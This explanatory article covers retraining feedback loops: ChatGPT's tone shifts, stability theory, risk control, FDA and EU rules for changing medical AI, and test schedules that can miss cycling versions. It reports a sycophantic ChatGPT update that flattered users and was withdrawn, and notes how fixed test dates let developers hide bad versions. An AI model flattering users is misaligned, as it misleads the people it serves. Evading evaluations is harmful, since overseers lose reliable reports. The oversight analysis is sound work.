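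In November, OpenAI made the next default model, GPT-5.1 Instant, warmer and more conversational. Users could also choose from additional tones, including "Friendly", "Efficient" and "Candid" (Axios, *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer*, 2025). The table lists the style changes that followed in the first half of 2026, based on OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and its announcements *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) and *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026).

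| Date in 2026 | Model | Announced change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 | more conversational |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 | more measured and grounded |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 | fewer caveats and overly declarative phrases |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 | fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 5 May | GPT-5.5 | more concise answers in a more natural tone |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 | easier to read, with fewer overly long or bullet-heavy answers |

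OpenAI said the 3 March update directly reflected user feedback. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes ChatGPT feel less ‘cringe’ with GPT-5.3 Instant update* (2026) reports that a growing number of users had found earlier versions stiff and overbearing. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less ‘cringe’* adds that GPT-5.2 could make unwarranted assumptions about users' intentions or emotions.

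A reversal was less evident that autumn. GPT-6 arrived in ordinary ChatGPT conversations in October, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* from mid-August to the end of October announce no change to the default tone. But flattery remained an issue. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian report from October, describes OpenAI as putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users who are wrong.

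### Whether these changes form a cycle

The case for a cycle is that OpenAI repeatedly moved ChatGPT's tone in one direction, heard complaints and moved it back. Emoji use is the clearest example. OpenAI announced more emojis in its January 2025 release notes and fewer in March. A month later, it made a much larger reversal when it released a sycophantic update and then withdrew it. Complaints about GPT-5 later led OpenAI to make the tone warmer again.

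A loop can cycle even when people make the decisions, as when farmers' planting choices make potato prices cycle. A company that adjusts a chatbot in response to complaints could make its behavior cycle too, even if no user's taste ever changes. Suppose half of the users want a warmth of 30 on a 100-point scale and the other half want 70. If the default is 70, only the first half complain, and if the company lowers it to 30, only the second half do. A company that always gives the complainers what they want will alternate between 30 and 70 and never try 50, which would leave both groups equally dissatisfied.

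OpenAI described a similar difficulty in April 2025, when it wrote that a single default can't suit 500 million weekly users. Letting people choose a tone should weaken this kind of feedback, because users who dislike the default can change it for themselves instead of asking the company to change it for everyone.

However, the record doesn't show regular alternation. Seven of the changes had a reasonably clear direction. ChatGPT became warmer in April 2025, then less warm with the rollback and again with GPT-5. It became warmer later in August, in November and in January 2026, then more measured in February. The direction reversed in three of the six steps between consecutive changes, which is the average expected from coin tosses, while strict alternation would have reversed it at every step. Seven changes are too few to rule out a longer or less regular cycle, and the later updates are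 hard to classify. Users had called the earlier tone both stiff and overbearing, so a more natural tone could mean either more warmth or less.

OpenAI's statements connect the sycophantic update to its withdrawal, and the complaints about GPT-5 to the warmer version, but they don't establish that GPT-5 was cold because OpenAI had overcorrected for flattery. If GPT-5's tone came from a new training process instead, there were two separate corrections and no complete cycle. Warmth and flattery may also be different traits. OpenAI tried to add warmth without flattery in August 2025, and if it succeeded, the model did not return to its earlier state.

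Other things changed at the same time. In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress. The *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) states that more than 170 mental-health experts helped with this work, which could have affected the model's tone for reasons unrelated to its popularity. Some changes didn't involve training. The release notes describe the January 2026 update as a change to the system prompt. An accident can also produce an apparent reversal. In January 2026, OpenAI unintentionally reduced how long GPT-5.2 could think in its extended mode, then restored the old level in February.

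After the first episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch. A cycle needs roughly the same response each time the loop returns to the same point, but the next flattering model would face tests that the April version did not. Users' reactions and staff decisions can reverse a chatbot's tone within days or weeks, but nobody has shown that ChatGPT's versions follow a cycle.

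### Records that would settle the question

The most basic requirement is to measure every version the same way. OpenAI could put the same questions to all saved versions, including the withdrawn one, and score warmth, flattery, length and emoji use separately. It would have to use the same judge throughout, because changing the judge could change the scores even when the models stayed the same. It would also have to save the system prompts. Release notes can't replace these measurements. OpenAI's notes on its models leave out the warmer tone of August 2025, and in August 2024 the company wrote that it could not yet say exactly how a new version's answers differed from the old one's.

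These scores would show whether traits return. To learn why, the company would also need to record which ratings and complaints it collected under each version, how much weight they had in training the next one, and why staff made each change. Hardt's method of calculating the feedback from successive versions would not work because new base models and safety updates also change the results.

An experiment could isolate the effect of users' reactions. OpenAI would randomly assign some users to a warm version and others to a cool one, then use the same base model and training method to train a successor on each group's feedback. Suppose the two deployed versions have warmth scores of 70 and 30. The table shows the feedback coefficient b that each of three possible results would give.

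| Successor of the warm version | Successor of the cool version | b | What repeated retraining would do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 40 | 0.5 | settle without alternating |
| 40 | 60 | −0.5 | alternate ever less and settle |
| 20 | 80 | −1.5 | alternate until it reached the limits of the scale |

The predictions in the last column assume that users respond the same way at every level of warmth. If they like a little flattery but dislike a lot of it, the experiment would need more than two versions.

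Random assignment matters because users choose their models. While GPT-4o was available again, users who missed its warmth could switch to it, and ratings from those who did no longer counted towards the default, GPT-5. The remaining ratings may have made GPT-5 look more popular than it was among all users. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, which could have brought some of these users back to the default model and changed its ratings even if the model had stayed the same.

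The experiment must also last long enough for people to tire of a trait. OpenAI could keep both versions unchanged for several weeks and compare each user's ratings at the start and end. If the warm version's ratings fell while the cool version's held steady, that would suggest users were tiring of warmth. If both fell, the cause would more likely be something else, such as a competitor's new model.

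## Guarantees for a mixture of models when no single model is stable

When a retraining loop keeps cycling, searching for a stable model by another method may also fail. There may be no stable model, as with the doctor who treats every patient whose predicted risk is at least 50%, and even when one exists, finding it can take impossibly long. A developer can instead choose at random among several models. This random choice is a *stable mixture* if no single fixed model beats it on the data it induces. For many common losses, a developer can always get as close to a stable mixture as desired. But this guarantee is about average prediction error, which is often not what an overseer most needs to know.

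### Why a stable model can be hard to find

If the parameters are bounded, the loss has curvature and the data change continuously with the model, at least one stable model exists. This follows from a many-dimensional version of the argument that a curve must touch the diagonal. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding such a model, even approximately, is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium once the feedback ratio ρ is slightly above 1. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only their own.

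Both problems belong to a class called PPAD, in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. One problem in the class involves a huge number of points joined by one-way arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and one out of it. The arrows form chains and closed loops, so a chain with a known start must also have an end. Following the arrows leads to that end, but if each point has a label of 100 binary digits, this can take up to 2¹⁰⁰ steps. A fast method for finding stable models would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

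The hard cases are quite ordinary-looking versions of the one-number loop with many numbers. The loss is the squared error, outcomes depend linearly on the predictions, and every prediction has to lie between 0 and 1. Without these limits, the developer could find the stable predictions by solving a system of linear equations. But the limits mean that each prediction may be at 0, at 1 or in between, which gives about 3.5 billion possible patterns for 20 items. There may be better methods than trying every pattern, but none can be fast in every case unless every problem in PPAD can be solved quickly.

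Weakening the feedback until ρ is only just above 1 doesn't remove the difficulty. Anagnostides and colleagues slow down a hard loop so that each retraining moves the model only a small fraction of the original distance. This brings ρ close to 1 without changing which models are stable, but a model must then meet a stricter standard to count as approximately stable. With a tolerance of 0.001, for example, some hard cases have a ρ of at most 1.07.

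Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a limit that doesn't rest on an unproven assumption about PPAD. If an algorithm can learn about the world only by proposing a model and seeing which model retraining returns, the number of retrainings it needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the worst case.

Finding a stable model may be much easier in actual loops. The simulated lender's loop settled even when ρ was at least 37. Nobody yet knows how hard the task is in the standard problem in which applicants disguise their features, and Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that it may be easier. A developer could also add a penalty large enough to bring ρ below 1, but they warn that this can eliminate the stable models that were worth finding.

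### Regret and stable mixtures

*Regret* is the total loss of the deployed models minus the total loss that the best fixed model would have had on the same data. An algorithm has low regret if its regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever data arrive. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* proves that such an algorithm produces a stable mixture for any distribution map, even a discontinuous one. If the algorithm has deployed T models, the mixture chooses each of them with probability 1/T. The mixture's *stability gap* is the most by which any fixed model could beat it on the data the mixture induces. On average, this gap is no larger than the regret divided by T.

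The proof compares the deployed models with an arbitrary rival. The difference in each round is the deployed model's expected loss on the data it induces minus the rival's expected loss on the same data. The average of these differences over T rounds is how much lower the rival's expected loss is than the mixture's. The developer sees only a sample of each round's data, so the observed differences deviate from the expected ones. These errors have an average of zero because the developer chose each model before its sample arrived. By the definition of regret, the average observed difference is at most the regret divided by T.

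This argument doesn't restrict how people respond to a model. A low-regret algorithm has to work even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data, and a population that reacts to a model can't be harder to handle than such an opponent.

Two familiar procedures have low regret. With gradient descent whose steps shrink over time, the gap falls roughly in proportion to 1/√T. Retraining on all past data also works if the loss has curvature, and the gap then falls faster, roughly in proportion to log(T)/T. Retraining on only the latest batch has no such guarantee.

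### The doctor's threshold again

In the doctor example, retraining on the latest batch gives a loss of 1 in every round, compared with 1/4 for always predicting one half. The regret per round therefore stays at 3/4, and the alternation between 0 and 1 is not a stable mixture.

Suppose instead the developer retrains on all past data, so each prediction is the average of all outcomes so far. Starting from 1, the predictions are 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and 3/7. From the third round on, every second prediction is 1/2, and the others approach 1/2 from below.

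| Rounds | Average loss, latest batch only | Average loss, all past data | Regret per round, all past data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 0.444 | 0.194 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.275 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.253 | 0.003 |

The patients' health still alternates in this loop, although someone who monitored the predictions or the loss would conclude that the loop had settled. A prediction of 0.5 triggers treatment and everyone stays well, while a prediction of 0.499 triggers none and everyone falls ill. In the long run half of the patients fall ill, although the treatment always works. Always predicting 1 would keep everyone healthy, but the prediction would be wrong for every patient, so a developer who judged the model by its accuracy would replace it.

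Retraining on all past data also stops the swings in the one-number loop with b = −1.2. The first five versions are 0, 1, 0.4, 0.44 and 0.448, and later versions settle at the stable value of 0.4545. This is a form of partial updating, because update t moves the model only 1/t of the way to the latest round's outcomes.

These shrinking steps make convergence very slow when feedback is strong and positive. In the click example with b = 0.9, removing 90% of the initial error would take about five billion rounds, compared with about 22 for ordinary retraining. Yet the stability gap is small from the start. If the model predicts 0 for an item of quality 1, the average outcome is 0.1, so the best prediction on those data is 0.1, which lowers the squared error by only 0.01. A small gap therefore doesn't mean that the predictions are close to those of a stable model.

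### How many deployments a mixture takes

With gradient descent, reducing the gap to g takes on the order of 1/g² deployments, or about 10,000 for a gap of 0.01. In a second paper, from September 2026, Farina and Perdomo reduce this to about d log(1/g), where d is the number of parameters. After each deployment, the developer uses the new data to find the direction in which the loss falls, discards the candidate models on the other side, and deploys one near the middle of those that remain. Once the remaining region is small enough, no single rival can beat every deployed model by more than g on the data that deployed model produced. The developer can then calculate, without further deployments, how often to use each model.

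With one parameter, this amounts to repeated halving. In the doctor example, the developer deploys 1/2, sees that everyone stays well and discards all higher predictions. At 1/4 everyone falls ill, so the developer discards all lower ones. The next deployments are 3/8, 7/16 and so on. After eight deployments, an even mixture of the first model and the last has a gap of about 0.002, which is smaller than the gap after 1,000 rounds of retraining on all past data.

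Farina and Perdomo also show that, when g is below roughly 1/d, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. But for a model with a million parameters, d log(1/g) is in the millions. The number of deployments gradient descent needs doesn't depend directly on the number of parameters, but 10,000 deployments at 40 a year would still take 250 years. The faster method is therefore most useful for small models, or for a developer who adjusts only a few parameters of a large one.

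Farina and Perdomo prove that when ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in their mixture gives a single model that is approximately stable, so the developer can use that model instead of the mixture. This works even at ρ = 1, where ordinary retraining can alternate forever, as it does at b = −1. Averaging fails in the doctor example, where ρ is infinite. The average of the two models there is about 0.498, which leaves every patient untreated and ill, and a prediction of 1 would fit those outcomes perfectly.

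The loss also has to be convex, which rules out most neural networks if their weights are the parameters. Farina and Perdomo give an example with the nonconvex loss 1 − (z − θ)², which is lower the farther the prediction θ is from the outcome z. If the outcome always equals the deployed prediction, every deployed model has the maximum loss of 1. But for any mixture of outcomes between 0 and 1, at least one of the fixed predictions 0 and 1 would have a loss of at most 3/4. Every mixture therefore has a gap of at least 1/4, whatever algorithm produces it.

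### What a stable mixture means for oversight

A mixture can have a small gap even if one of its models is bad. Suppose 99 models in a mixture of 100 do exactly as well as the best fixed model, and the last has a loss 0.5 higher. The gap is only 0.005, but anyone served by the last model gets much worse predictions. To rule this out, an evaluator would have to test every model in the mixture on the data that model induces.

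The guarantee also covers only the loss used in training. As in the doctor example, a mixture can be stable while half of the people it affects suffer avoidable harm. A developer could measure harm separately for each model, but low regret on prediction error doesn't imply low regret on harm. Stability doesn't guarantee accurate predictions either. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* cites worst-case examples in which stable solutions have the highest possible loss after deployment.

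How the developer uses the mixture also matters, because two schemes with the same average loss can affect people differently. If a hospital drew a model at random for each patient, everyone would have the same chance of treatment, but identical patients could get different decisions. If it used each model for a month, everyone who fell ill in the wrong month would go untreated.

The theorem assumes that people respond to the particular model they meet. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* gives the example of a school authority that draws a model for each student, who then responds to that model's prediction. But loan applicants who knew that a lender drew one of two scoring rules at random would probably prepare for both. The data would then differ from the data collected under each rule alone, and the mixture might no longer be stable.

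The theorem also covers several developers who influence one another's data. If each has low regret, a random choice among past rounds is stable for all of them, however many there are. But they must all use the same round, so competing firms would have to coordinate which old versions they used. If they drew independently, they could create combinations of models that had never occurred together.

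If the data depend on the whole history of deployments, the result is weaker still. It then applies only to the past deployments, over which the models' average loss was close to that of the best fixed model on the same data. Redeploying those models in a random order would create a new history, which the theorem does not cover.

### Bounding the risk at every step

A regulator may prefer a limit that every deployed version has to meet. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides one for systems in which the developer leaves the model unchanged and adjusts a single decision threshold. In its credit example, the system automatically approves applicants whose predicted risk is low enough and sends everyone else to a human reviewer. The limit applies to the rate at which the system automatically approves people who later fall seriously behind on their payments.

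The procedure starts with a threshold so strict that this risk is zero, then loosens it in steps. Before each step, the developer uses data collected under the current threshold to estimate the risk of looser ones. The developer adds a margin for sampling error and a second margin, proportional to the size of the step, for the applicants' response. The developer then chooses the loosest threshold that keeps the total within the limit. The procedure stops when the next step would be too small to matter.

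For example, suppose the limit is 0.30, the sampling margin is 0.04 and the response margin is 1.4 times the step. Even if the estimated risk were zero, the first step could be no larger than 0.26/1.4, or about 0.19. A larger response margin makes the procedure safer but slower. The threshold can't cycle because it only moves in one direction.

Li and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, such as 90%, the risk stays within the limit at every step. The proof requires the response margin to be at least as large as the applicants' actual response, which the developer usually doesn't know. It also fails if a small change in the threshold can make the losses jump, as in the doctor example, because no finite margin is then large enough.

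A test of the procedure used real credit records and simulated applicants. Anyone who could get automatic approval by lowering their predicted risk by 0.3 did so. With 2,000 records per step and a risk limit of 0.3, the procedure kept the risk within the limit when the response margin was large enough. Some smaller margins also worked, including one of 0.5 per unit of threshold, although the true sensitivity was known only to be at most 1.38. The theorem's requirement can therefore be stricter than necessary, but a developer can't count on that.

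Li and colleagues extend the method to the average of the worst 10% of losses, which is closer to what a safety regulator might want. The response margin must then be ten times the sensitivity. In a test where only 6.4% of borrowers fell seriously behind, they used 10,000 records per step because most records contained no loss to learn from.

This guarantee is stronger than a stable mixture's because it covers each threshold that the developer deploys. But it doesn't cover harms outside the chosen measure of risk. The old estimates could also be wrong if the developer retrained the model too or if the economy changed. The procedure never tightens the threshold again, so going back would require a separate rule.

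### Reliable error bars once a loop has settled

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers rather than one, and guarantees that the set contains the true answer in, say, 90% of cases. A developer chooses the size of the sets by checking them against recent cases that the model hasn't seen. The guarantee holds if future cases come from the same source as the cases used for the check. A retraining loop can easily change that source.

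In the doctor example, if the developer checks the sets on data from the previous round, when everyone fell ill, the sets will contain only "ill". They will then be wrong every time in the next round, when everyone is treated. Pooling both rounds doesn't help much. Half the patients in the pooled data are ill and half are well, so a set with 90% coverage has to include both answers, which gives the doctor no information.

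Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study which guarantees are possible at a stable model, assuming one exists. They define sensitivity as the most that the probability of any event can change when the predictor changes by one unit. If sensitivity can be 1 or more, no procedure using finite data can always guarantee both the required coverage and prediction sets that exclude some outcomes. Below 1, the amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1/(1 − sensitivity)². A sensitivity of 0.5 therefore requires about four times as much data as a sensitivity of 0, and a sensitivity of 0.9 requires about 100 times as much.

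The lending example shows when a decision threshold is harmless. A loan changes an applicant's probability of default, but moving the cut-off slightly affects only applicants whose scores lie between the old cut-off and the new one. The sensitivity is the effect of a loan multiplied by the density of applicants near the cut-off. If a loan changes the default probability by 0.1 and the density is 3, the sensitivity is 0.3, and the lender needs about twice as much data. The doctor's patients, by contrast, all had the same predicted risk, so whenever that risk crossed the cut-off, every patient's treatment changed.

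Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that when a loop has not exactly reached the stable model, the loss of coverage is at most the sensitivity multiplied by the remaining distance. With a sensitivity of 0.5 and a distance of 0.04, sets designed for 90% coverage would still cover at least 88% at the stable model. A loop that keeps cycling may have no stable model to approach. The developer can still collect fresh data under each version and adjust its sets before relying on them, provided people respond to that version the same way while it is in use. The sets become unreliable again at the next retraining.

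### Describing a loop by where it can end up

Some game theorists no longer use equilibrium to describe what learning players do. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) showed in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that in some games, no learning rule of a very general kind converges to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point. The result covers any deterministic rule that sets the next strategies as a continuous function of the current ones and leaves players where they are once they reach an equilibrium. Convergence here means that some quantity falls steadily until play reaches the equilibria.

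In their example, two players have three strategies each, and the equilibria form a closed ring. Not every starting point can lead to the ring in this way. If every one did, play would gradually squeeze the whole space of strategies, which has no hole, into a thin band around the ring, and a continuous movement of this kind can't create the hole in the band.

Approximate equilibria don't always avoid the problem. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), an earlier version of the work, describes a family of games in which no such rule converges even to approximate equilibria. With payoffs between 0 and 1, this holds for tolerances of up to about 0.09.

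Milionis and colleagues describe two ways around the theorem. In games without such unusual sets of equilibria, a rule that converges does exist, but the one they construct must first calculate an equilibrium, which is PPAD-complete. Rules that involve chance can also succeed, because players who keep jumping to random strategies eventually come close to an equilibrium, but this can take exponentially long. The theorem doesn't conflict with the result on stable mixtures, which concerns a random choice among all past rounds and doesn't require the latest round to be near an equilibrium.

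Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, instead propose describing a game by its chain recurrent set. This contains every state to which play could return if someone occasionally nudged it by an arbitrarily small amount. The set includes equilibria, cycles and chaotic regions, but can be hard to calculate.

*Sink equilibria* are easier to find. They are defined on a graph that has a point for each combination of the players' strategies, and an arrow from one point to another wherever a single player would gain by making that switch. A sink equilibrium is a group of points that no arrow leaves and in which every point can be reached from every other by following the arrows. In the inspection game, the arrows form a cycle through all four combinations of complying or cutting corners and inspecting or not, so the four together are one sink equilibrium.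 If the developer had a third option that was always worse for it than the other two, no arrow would lead from them to it, and the sink equilibrium would exclude it.

*α-Rank* uses a similar idea to rank competing agents. It models populations in which nearly everyone uses the same strategy and a rare new one sometimes takes over, then ranks strategies by the share of time the process spends at each. The three chatbot answers A, B and C, which beat one another in a circle, would each get a third of the time and rank equally. If a fourth answer beat all three, the process would spend almost all its time on that one. A developer could rank saved versions of a model this way instead of comparing each one only with its predecessor.

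These descriptions can be more informative than an equilibrium. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) reviews a known family of three-player games in which a sink equilibrium, a cycle of six strategy combinations, predicts behaviour under the replicator equation far better than the Nash equilibrium does. The players can also get far higher payoffs on the cycle than at the Nash equilibrium. The paper also proves that whenever a sink equilibrium is a simple cycle, it attracts nearby play, regardless of how large the gains along it are.

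An overseer could test every combination of strategies in a sink equilibrium, not only the current one. But *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) disproves the conjecture that each long-run outcome of the replicator equation corresponds to exactly one sink equilibrium. Every such outcome contains at least one, but it can also contain several, along with mixtures of strategies that belong to none of them. The match is exact in two-player games that meet a condition given in the paper, including zero-sum games. In other games, an overseer who tested only the combinations in the sink could miss states that the players would reach. The method also requires a complete list of strategies and knowledge of who gains from each switch, which an overseer rarely has for customers, fraudsters or rival firms.

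## Approving medical software that keeps changing, and when to test it

When a manufacturer retrains medical software on new patient data, the regulator has to decide whether the new version needs its own approval. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a list of future changes together with the first version. The EU has a similar rule for AI systems that keep learning. Neither sets a schedule for tests designed to reveal a cycle.

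Fybish and Susnjak (2025) explain in *When Predictions Shape Reality* that medical predictions can defeat or fulfil themselves. A hospital that expects a discharged patient to return may arrange follow-up care that prevents the return, whereas doctors who expect a patient to die may withdraw life-saving treatment. Self-defeating predictions can make retrained models alternate. Fybish and Susnjak add that a loop's effects may appear only after a model has been in use for some time, so a test just before release can miss them.

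### What a change plan contains

American manufacturers set out future changes in a predetermined change control plan. Under FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their impact. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that the manufacturer must follow the plan exactly. Any significant change outside the plan still needs a new submission.

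In the December 2024 version of the guidance, the FDA recommended that the description list a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining on more data from the same kind of patients or supporting another make of scanner. It should also state how often updates are likely, whether they will happen automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

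The testing protocol covers data collection, retraining, evaluation and release. It should specify what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data, drift in the data or a date. The manufacturer keeps test data separate from training data and sets the pass mark in advance. If a version fails for reasons connected with the plan, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release that version. The impact assessment then compares the original device with versions that each contain a single change, and considers the combined effect of all the changes.

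One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided the software still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. A version that meets this standard needs no new submission. If the manufacturer finds that the retrained model can also predict instability and wants to market it for that purpose, the manufacturer needs a new submission. In another example, a manufacturer follows its plan for retraining software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard. This also requires a new submission.

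The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor safety and performance after each update. It also asks whether they have criteria for returning devices to an earlier version.

### Heart-scan software with an approved plan

In February 2023, the FDA authorised a plan for changing Caption Health's software, which uses ultrasound images to estimate how much of the blood in the heart's left ventricle leaves with each beat. According to Innolitics, the FDA had already cleared the software, and the submission added the plan. The rule for this type of device entered the federal regulations in June 2026. In the Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), the FDA identifies three risks: the software may be inaccurate from the start, a planned change may make it inaccurate, or users may misunderstand a change.

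The manufacturer must therefore test the software on independent data, with enough cases from important groups of patients to estimate its performance for each group. The label must disclose the plan, describe the changes made so far, summarise current performance and include a version history. The history can help hospitals during a recall. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Caption Interpretation Auto Ejection Fraction Software* (2021) identifies the recalled software as version 1.2.0, so a hospital that knew its version could tell whether the recall applied. However, the rule doesn't explicitly require the history to include the performance of each earlier version, which an auditor would need to see a cycle.

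This software is unlikely to alternate, because its estimate doesn't change the heart in the image. It could still reinforce its own errors if the doctors who supply the reference answers for the next training set have seen its estimates and lean towards them. The FDA asks manufacturers whether errors in the reference answers are correlated with the software's errors.

Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* describes two other plans. Apple tests changes to its feature for detecting irregular heart rhythms against a fixed version, 2.0. Beacon Biosignals may change several parts of its software for identifying sleep stages, including the machine-learning model. In November 2024, an FDA official said the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, Healthcare Dive reported. This suggests that the plans approved by then covered software that changes only when the manufacturer releases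 a new version.

### Comparing each version with the original

The FDA recommends comparing every new version with both the last version and the original. Suppose a manufacturer compared each new version only with the last one and accepted a loss of up to one percentage point in sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that the software detects. Ten updates could reduce sensitivity from 95% to 85%. If the manufacturer also required every version to stay within two points of the original, sensitivity could not fall below 93%.

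The same comparison can interrupt a cycle. In the chatbot example with circular preferences, each version beat the one before it, but B lost to A, the original. A developer who required every version to do about as well as the original would therefore reject B. This check would fail if the original were instead an earlier version so poor that A, B and C all beat it. Comparing each candidate with every saved version would still show that B loses to A, but rejecting every version that loses to an earlier one might also block useful updates.

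Both comparisons depend on the test data. In the example of the doctor with the 50% cut-off, suppose the original model predicts 1 and its successor predicts 0. The new model is always right on test cases from the latest round, when everyone got treatment and stayed well, so it passes easily and does harm once released. It would have failed every time on the original test cases, which came from untreated patients.

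Testing on old cases can therefore reveal a harmful reversal that looks like an improvement on new cases. But the FDA also wants test results to represent current patients and standards of care, and asks how newer data will complement or replace older data. A manufacturer that reported results on old and new cases separately would at least show the conflict between them.

The American rules don't depend on versions settling. A plan can provide for updates once a year, less often or continuously. But testing before release relies on the assumption that data collected under earlier versions will still describe patients once the new version is in use. That assumption is reasonable for heart measurements but doubtful for readmission forecasts.

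### Europe's rules on systems that keep learning

Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act explicitly addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they enter use. Providers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. It's less clear whether this covers an accurate readmission forecast that defeats itself, because the forecast need not be biased.

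Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Under Article 43, such a change requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. Suppose a provider declared that sensitivity would stay between 85% and 95%, and the assessor accepted this range. A model whose sensitivity alternated between those two values would remain within the range, so the alternation alone would not require a new assessment.

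The Act's preamble describes continued learning as automatic adaptation. A model that staff retrain by hand every quarter may therefore fall outside the provision on feedback loops, even if it affects later data in the same way. The FDA's guidance covers both automatic and manual updates.

Article 72 is the provision best suited to systems that don't settle. Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to check that it still complies. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems, which could matter in markets where several models change one another's data. The article sets no testing interval, so how well monitoring detects cycles depends on each provider's plan.

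As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act originally set a date of 2 August 2027 for such products and 2 August 2026 for other high-risk uses, such as credit scoring. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than August 2028 for medical devices and December 2027 for the other uses.

Britain is also examining change plans for medical AI. The *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* says that retraining can affect clinical results in ways that are not immediately obvious, even if the software's purpose stays the same. This is a reason to define in advance how manufacturers will control changes.

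### Retesting general-purpose models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have often tied new tests to growth in capability. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or after six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised their policies.

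Triggers of this kind suit dangers that grow with capability, even if a model's behaviour never settles. But a chatbot that alternated between flattery and coldness without becoming more capable would never reach a compute threshold. OpenAI's promise to test for sycophancy before every release would be more useful in that case.

### How a test schedule can hide a cycle

Suppose each retraining switches a hospital's readmission model between two versions. Avoidable harm affects 1% of discharged patients under one version and 9% under the other. An inspector who tests the model after every second retraining always measures the same rate. Including more patients in each test would make that measurement more precise but would not reveal the other rate.

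In general, an inspector who tests a cycle of period p every k retrainings eventually sees p/gcd(p, k) of its phases, where gcd is the greatest common divisor. By the nth test after the first, the model has been retrained nk more times. The phases start repeating when nk is first a multiple of p, which happens at n = p/gcd(p, k). The table gives the number of phases seen.

| Period of the cycle | Every 2nd version | Every 3rd | Every 4th | Every 5th |
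| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 12 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 12 |

Testing more often can reveal fewer phases of a cycle. If the cycle has period four, testing every third version reveals all four phases, but testing every second version reveals only two. Testing every fifth version reveals every phase for all the periods in the table, but it would show only one phase of a cycle of period five. It is also slow, since the 12 tests needed for a cycle of period 12 would span 55 retrainings.

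The formula applies only to loops that repeat exactly, but irregular loops can cause similar problems. In the chaotic market with a total influence of 14, an inspector who tested every second version would eventually record irregular values, all on one side of the stable weight.

Randomly timed tests have no fixed relationship to the cycle. If one phase in four is bad, the chance that six randomly timed tests all miss it is (3/4)⁶, or about 18%. With 11 tests, the chance falls to about 4%. The next table compares three ways of using six tests, assuming the first two schedules start at a random point in the cycle.

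| Schedule | Period 4, one bad version | Period 12, one bad version | Period 12, three bad versions in a row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six versions in a row | 0% missed | 50% missed | 33% missed |
| Every second version | 50% missed | 50% missed | 0% missed |
| Six random versions | 18% missed | 59% missed | 18% missed |

In each of these cases, some other schedule works better than random timing. But with random timing, the chance of missing a fault depends only on the share of bad versions, not their order, so an inspector can calculate it without knowing the pattern. Developers also can't prepare an unusually good version for a test date they don't know, which matters if they adapt to inspectors as they do in the inspection game.

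Testing a random version is more likely to catch a short-lived fault than testing on a random day. The sycophantic GPT-4o update was in full use for only about three days, so a test on one random day in April 2025 would have had about a one-in-ten chance of encountering it. If there had been only two versions that month, testing one at random would have found it half the time. Testing on random days is still better for estimating what users typically experience.

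### The average and the worst version

Testing every version avoids these gaps if the updates come as separate versions, but averaging the results can still hide the cycle. The readmission model that alternates between harming 1% and 9% of patients has the same average as one that always harms 5%, but if each version serves 10,000 patients, its worse version harms 900 of them rather than 500. An evaluator should therefore report the worst version as well as the average, as for a mixture of models.

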